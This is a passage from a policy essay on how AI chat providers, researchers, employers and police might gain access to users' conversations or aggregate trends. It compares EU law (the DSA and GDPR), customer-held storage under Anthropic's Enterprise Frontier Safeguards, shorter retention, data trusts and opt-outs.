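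The DSA could also restrain advertisers. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 European markets on August 24, and it will have to publish a searchable collection of them. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the collection to include the context hints that advertisers supply. Anyone could then check whether a recruitment agency had asked to appear beside conversations about leaving a job. OpenAI might object that the law covers ads aimed at groups of people, while the hints describe conversations.

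### Limits on purpose in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with purpose most directly. A company must tell people why it is collecting their data and may not later use the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. To judge compatibility, it has to consider how closely the two purposes are connected, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect people. The GDPR treats research and statistics as compatible if the company takes suitable precautions.

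These rules apply to the labelling of Dana's chat even if the company publishes only a total. A stricter rule covers health data, including questions about someone's own abortion. The company needs a special ground to process this data, such as explicit consent, and its ordinary business interests don't count as one. A question about immigration status may reveal someone's ethnic origin, which is also specially protected, although immigration status itself is not. The Commission's rules on Article 40 supply a special ground for sharing specially protected data with vetted researchers.

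A company that relies on the allowance for statistics isn't supposed to use the results to support decisions about a particular person. That would rule out denying Sam a promotion because of how many questions his team asked, but probably not moving the whole team's work to another depot.

The GDPR stops applying to totals once they meet the European tests for anonymity, which leaves a bigger gap. The law can prevent a company from producing a figure for a bad purpose, but it has little control over who uses the figure afterwards. Enforcement is also difficult, because regulators often rely on complaints and few people know which statistics include their data.

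### Storage that the customer controls

Some business customers don't want the provider to hold their conversations. Anthropic had offered many of them zero data retention, under which it keeps nothing. On June 9, 2026, it made an exception for its most capable models and began keeping conversations with those models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The company's reason was that it can't detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts if it discards each conversation immediately.

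Many banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't accept this. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Under EFS, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains, the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends any warning straight to the customer, whose staff investigate.

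EFS entered public beta in November. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), each warning is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or replies, and no employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services, the cloud company, not Anthropic, runs the monitoring software. Customers can't opt out of monitoring altogether, because they still have to store data that the software can check, according to The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models*. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* examines EFS alongside OpenAI's comparable system, Private Safety Processing.

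This is a strong arrangement for keeping a provider's safety system away from its sales staff. The software looks for a few specified dangers, and Anthropic may not use the conversations to train its models. The banks were especially worried about human access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the head of a security group whose members helped with the design as saying that they had defined "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

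But EFS protects the company that buys Claude, not its employees. Anthropic's smart reports don't allow custom questions about health or union activity, but Anthropic can't stop an employer with its own copy of the conversations from asking any other company's model the same questions.

Sending warnings to the customer also assumes that the customer wants to stop the misuse. If the directors of a small firm were using Claude to defraud people, the warning would go to their own firm. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what it would do if a customer ignored a warning about itself. Outside researchers lose access too, because they would have to ask each customer separately.

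### Deleting conversations sooner

A company can't misuse conversations it has deleted. Anthropic keeps consumer chats for up to five years if the user lets it train on them, and for 30 days if not. Suppose people in one county have 200 conversations a month about abortion pills. A police order for all of them would yield about 200 conversations under the 30-day period and about 12,000 under the five-year one.

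EFF recommends that companies store less data because police and private litigants eventually seek whatever is stored. Once data is deleted, a company can't use it for a new purpose, even if it abandons an earlier promise about how the data would be used. But a court can order a company to stop deleting data, as one did with ChatGPT, and a company can still count conversations each month and keep the counts after the conversations are deleted.

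Deletion also hinders good uses. An outside auditor couldn't recheck last year's figure for suicidal planning if the conversations were gone. A company can also answer a request under Article 40 by showing that the data no longer exists. Keeping a small sealed sample for audits would solve part of this, but a court could obtain that sample too.

### A board, trust or cooperative for users

All of these arrangements leave users without a vote. Hitzig, the former OpenAI economist, proposed a binding board or a data trust. Unlike a company's managers, the trustees would have a legal duty to act in users' interests. No large AI company appears to have given such a body control over its users' conversations.

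MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, has tried something similar on a small scale. Its members decide study by study whether to share their records, and they elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests. This arrangement suits people who have joined to support medical research. But most chatbot users would probably ignore a stream of requests or approve them all just to clear them, so an elected board would make most of the decisions.

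A plan in Toronto shows how a trust can be too weak. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust for data from a new neighbourhood full of sensors. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser in 2018 after learning that other companies wouldn't have to remove identifying details when they collected the data. Sidewalk Labs dropped the project in 2020, so the trust never started work.

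A trust could control which questions anyone asks about people's stored chats, though it couldn't hold the only copy, because the company needs to read a message to answer it. This control would add a check that Google's sealed hardware lacks, since the hardware checks the program but not the question put to the model. For example, a developer who wanted to ask whether people sound ill in their recordings would have to explain why to the trust's board.

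Such a board would be too slow to act during an attack, so it would have to review urgent safety searches afterwards. It would also need its own budget and staff, because a board that relies on the company for both may be reluctant to refuse the company's requests often.

### What opting out covers

Anthropic doesn't promise to leave people's chats alone if they opt out of training, though people may assume it does. Its 2025 announcement presents the setting as a choice about training and doesn't mention aggregate analysis. An earlier version of its privacy policy listed improving its services and conducting research separately from its promise about training. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* says the company usually relies on its contract with the user or on its legitimate interests to process data, and neither requires the user to opt in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal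 data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic may still process some content after someone opts out.

A Claude user should therefore assume that opting out of training doesn't opt them out of aggregate analysis. Individual studies may still exclude people who opt out, but a company could choose differently for its next study. OpenAI left out people who had refused training when it studied ChatGPT use, and METR's sample of Claude Code sessions included only people who had allowed it. Europeans also have a legal right to object when a company relies on its legitimate interests to process their data, whatever their training setting.

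Anthropic makes clearer promises about the chats people let it train on. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?*, the company separates these chats from the user's ID before training on them, and it doesn't use the personal data in them to contact people or build profiles of them.

Consent means little if people don't know what they are agreeing to. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient couldn't identify anyone. Constantin argues that OpenAI therefore had to tell users about its contractors. OpenAI didn't answer when the news site 404 Media asked where it had done so, but it pointed to a help page after the story came out.

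A provider could offer separate settings for research, product development and advertising. It couldn't make safety monitoring optional, because people who misuse the system would be especially likely to turn it off. Optional research would underrepresent the people with the most to fear, because they are the most likely to refuse.

Suppose that 500 people in a county ask about their immigration status. Across all users, 30% have opted out of research, but among these 500 it is 60%. The count would be 200. If researchers corrected it using the general opt-out rate, they would get

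200 / 0.7 ≈ 286

which is 43% too low. If news of a police raid then pushed the group's opt-out rate to 80%, the count would halve to 100, and it would look as if people had stopped asking.

Providers could also show users the labels on their own conversations. Dana might see "resignation letter, pregnancy not to be mentioned" and decide that she didn't want it included in any study. She could also correct mistaken labels. However, anyone who picked up her phone could read that label much faster than the chat, and the company would have to keep it longer than it needs to for counting conversations.

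### One request, four viewers

Suppose four organisations want the same monthly trend in how many people in one region ask about abortion or their immigration status. A provider's safety team wants to know whether the assistant gives dangerous medical advice or wrong legal deadlines. A university wants to know whether people turn to chatbots when a local clinic closes. A meat-packing company wants to know how many of its staff might leave if immigration inspections begin. The police want to know where to look for offenders.

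| Arrangement | Safety team | University | Employer | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal separation | Gets the trend and can trace accounts | Gets what the provider publishes | Gets what the provider publishes | Can demand records |
| Contract with researchers | Unaffected | Gets it if the provider agrees | Gets nothing | Can demand the researchers' copy |
| DSA Article 40 (EU, ChatGPT) | Unaffected | Might get it | Can't apply | Can't apply |
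| GDPR (EU) | Needs a special ground for health data | Has the best case | Has almost no case | Follow a separate law |
| Customer-held storage | Gets no trend and can't read chats | Must ask each customer | Can count its own staff's questions | Can demand the customer's copy |
| 30-day retention | Has a month of chats and any saved totals | Same | Same, unless it keeps its own copy | Can reach a month of chats |
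| Independent board | Gets it, perhaps with later review | Gets it if the board approves | Probably gets nothing | Can override the board with a valid warrant |
| Opt-outs | Misses people who refuse | Misses people who refuse | Has staff who may fear refusing | Can override them with a valid warrant |

The safety team may not need the regional trend. It could find many dangerous answers by posing as a resident of the region and asking the assistant test questions. It would need real conversations to learn how often people receive those answers, but it could measure that without identifying them.

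Most of these arrangements would keep the trend from the employer. Customer-held storage is the exception, because the employer already has its own workers' conversations. In Europe, the GDPR could still stop the employer from analysing them for this purpose. Elsewhere, workers may have to rely on employment law or keep such questions off their work accounts.

Few of the rules would stop the police from getting the data. Contracts, boards and opt-outs bind only the people who agreed to them, and a valid warrant overrides all three. Deleting data is more effective because it leaves less to hand over.

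The university has the best claim to the trend, but it could accidentally reveal the trend to everyone else. Researchers who use Article 40 have to publish their results free of charge, so if they publish monthly figures for each county, the employer and the police can read them. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring researchers, as a condition of approval, to combine several counties and wait a year before publishing, for example. A health ministry would still learn that questions about abortion rise after clinics close, but investigators wouldn't learn which county to visit this month.
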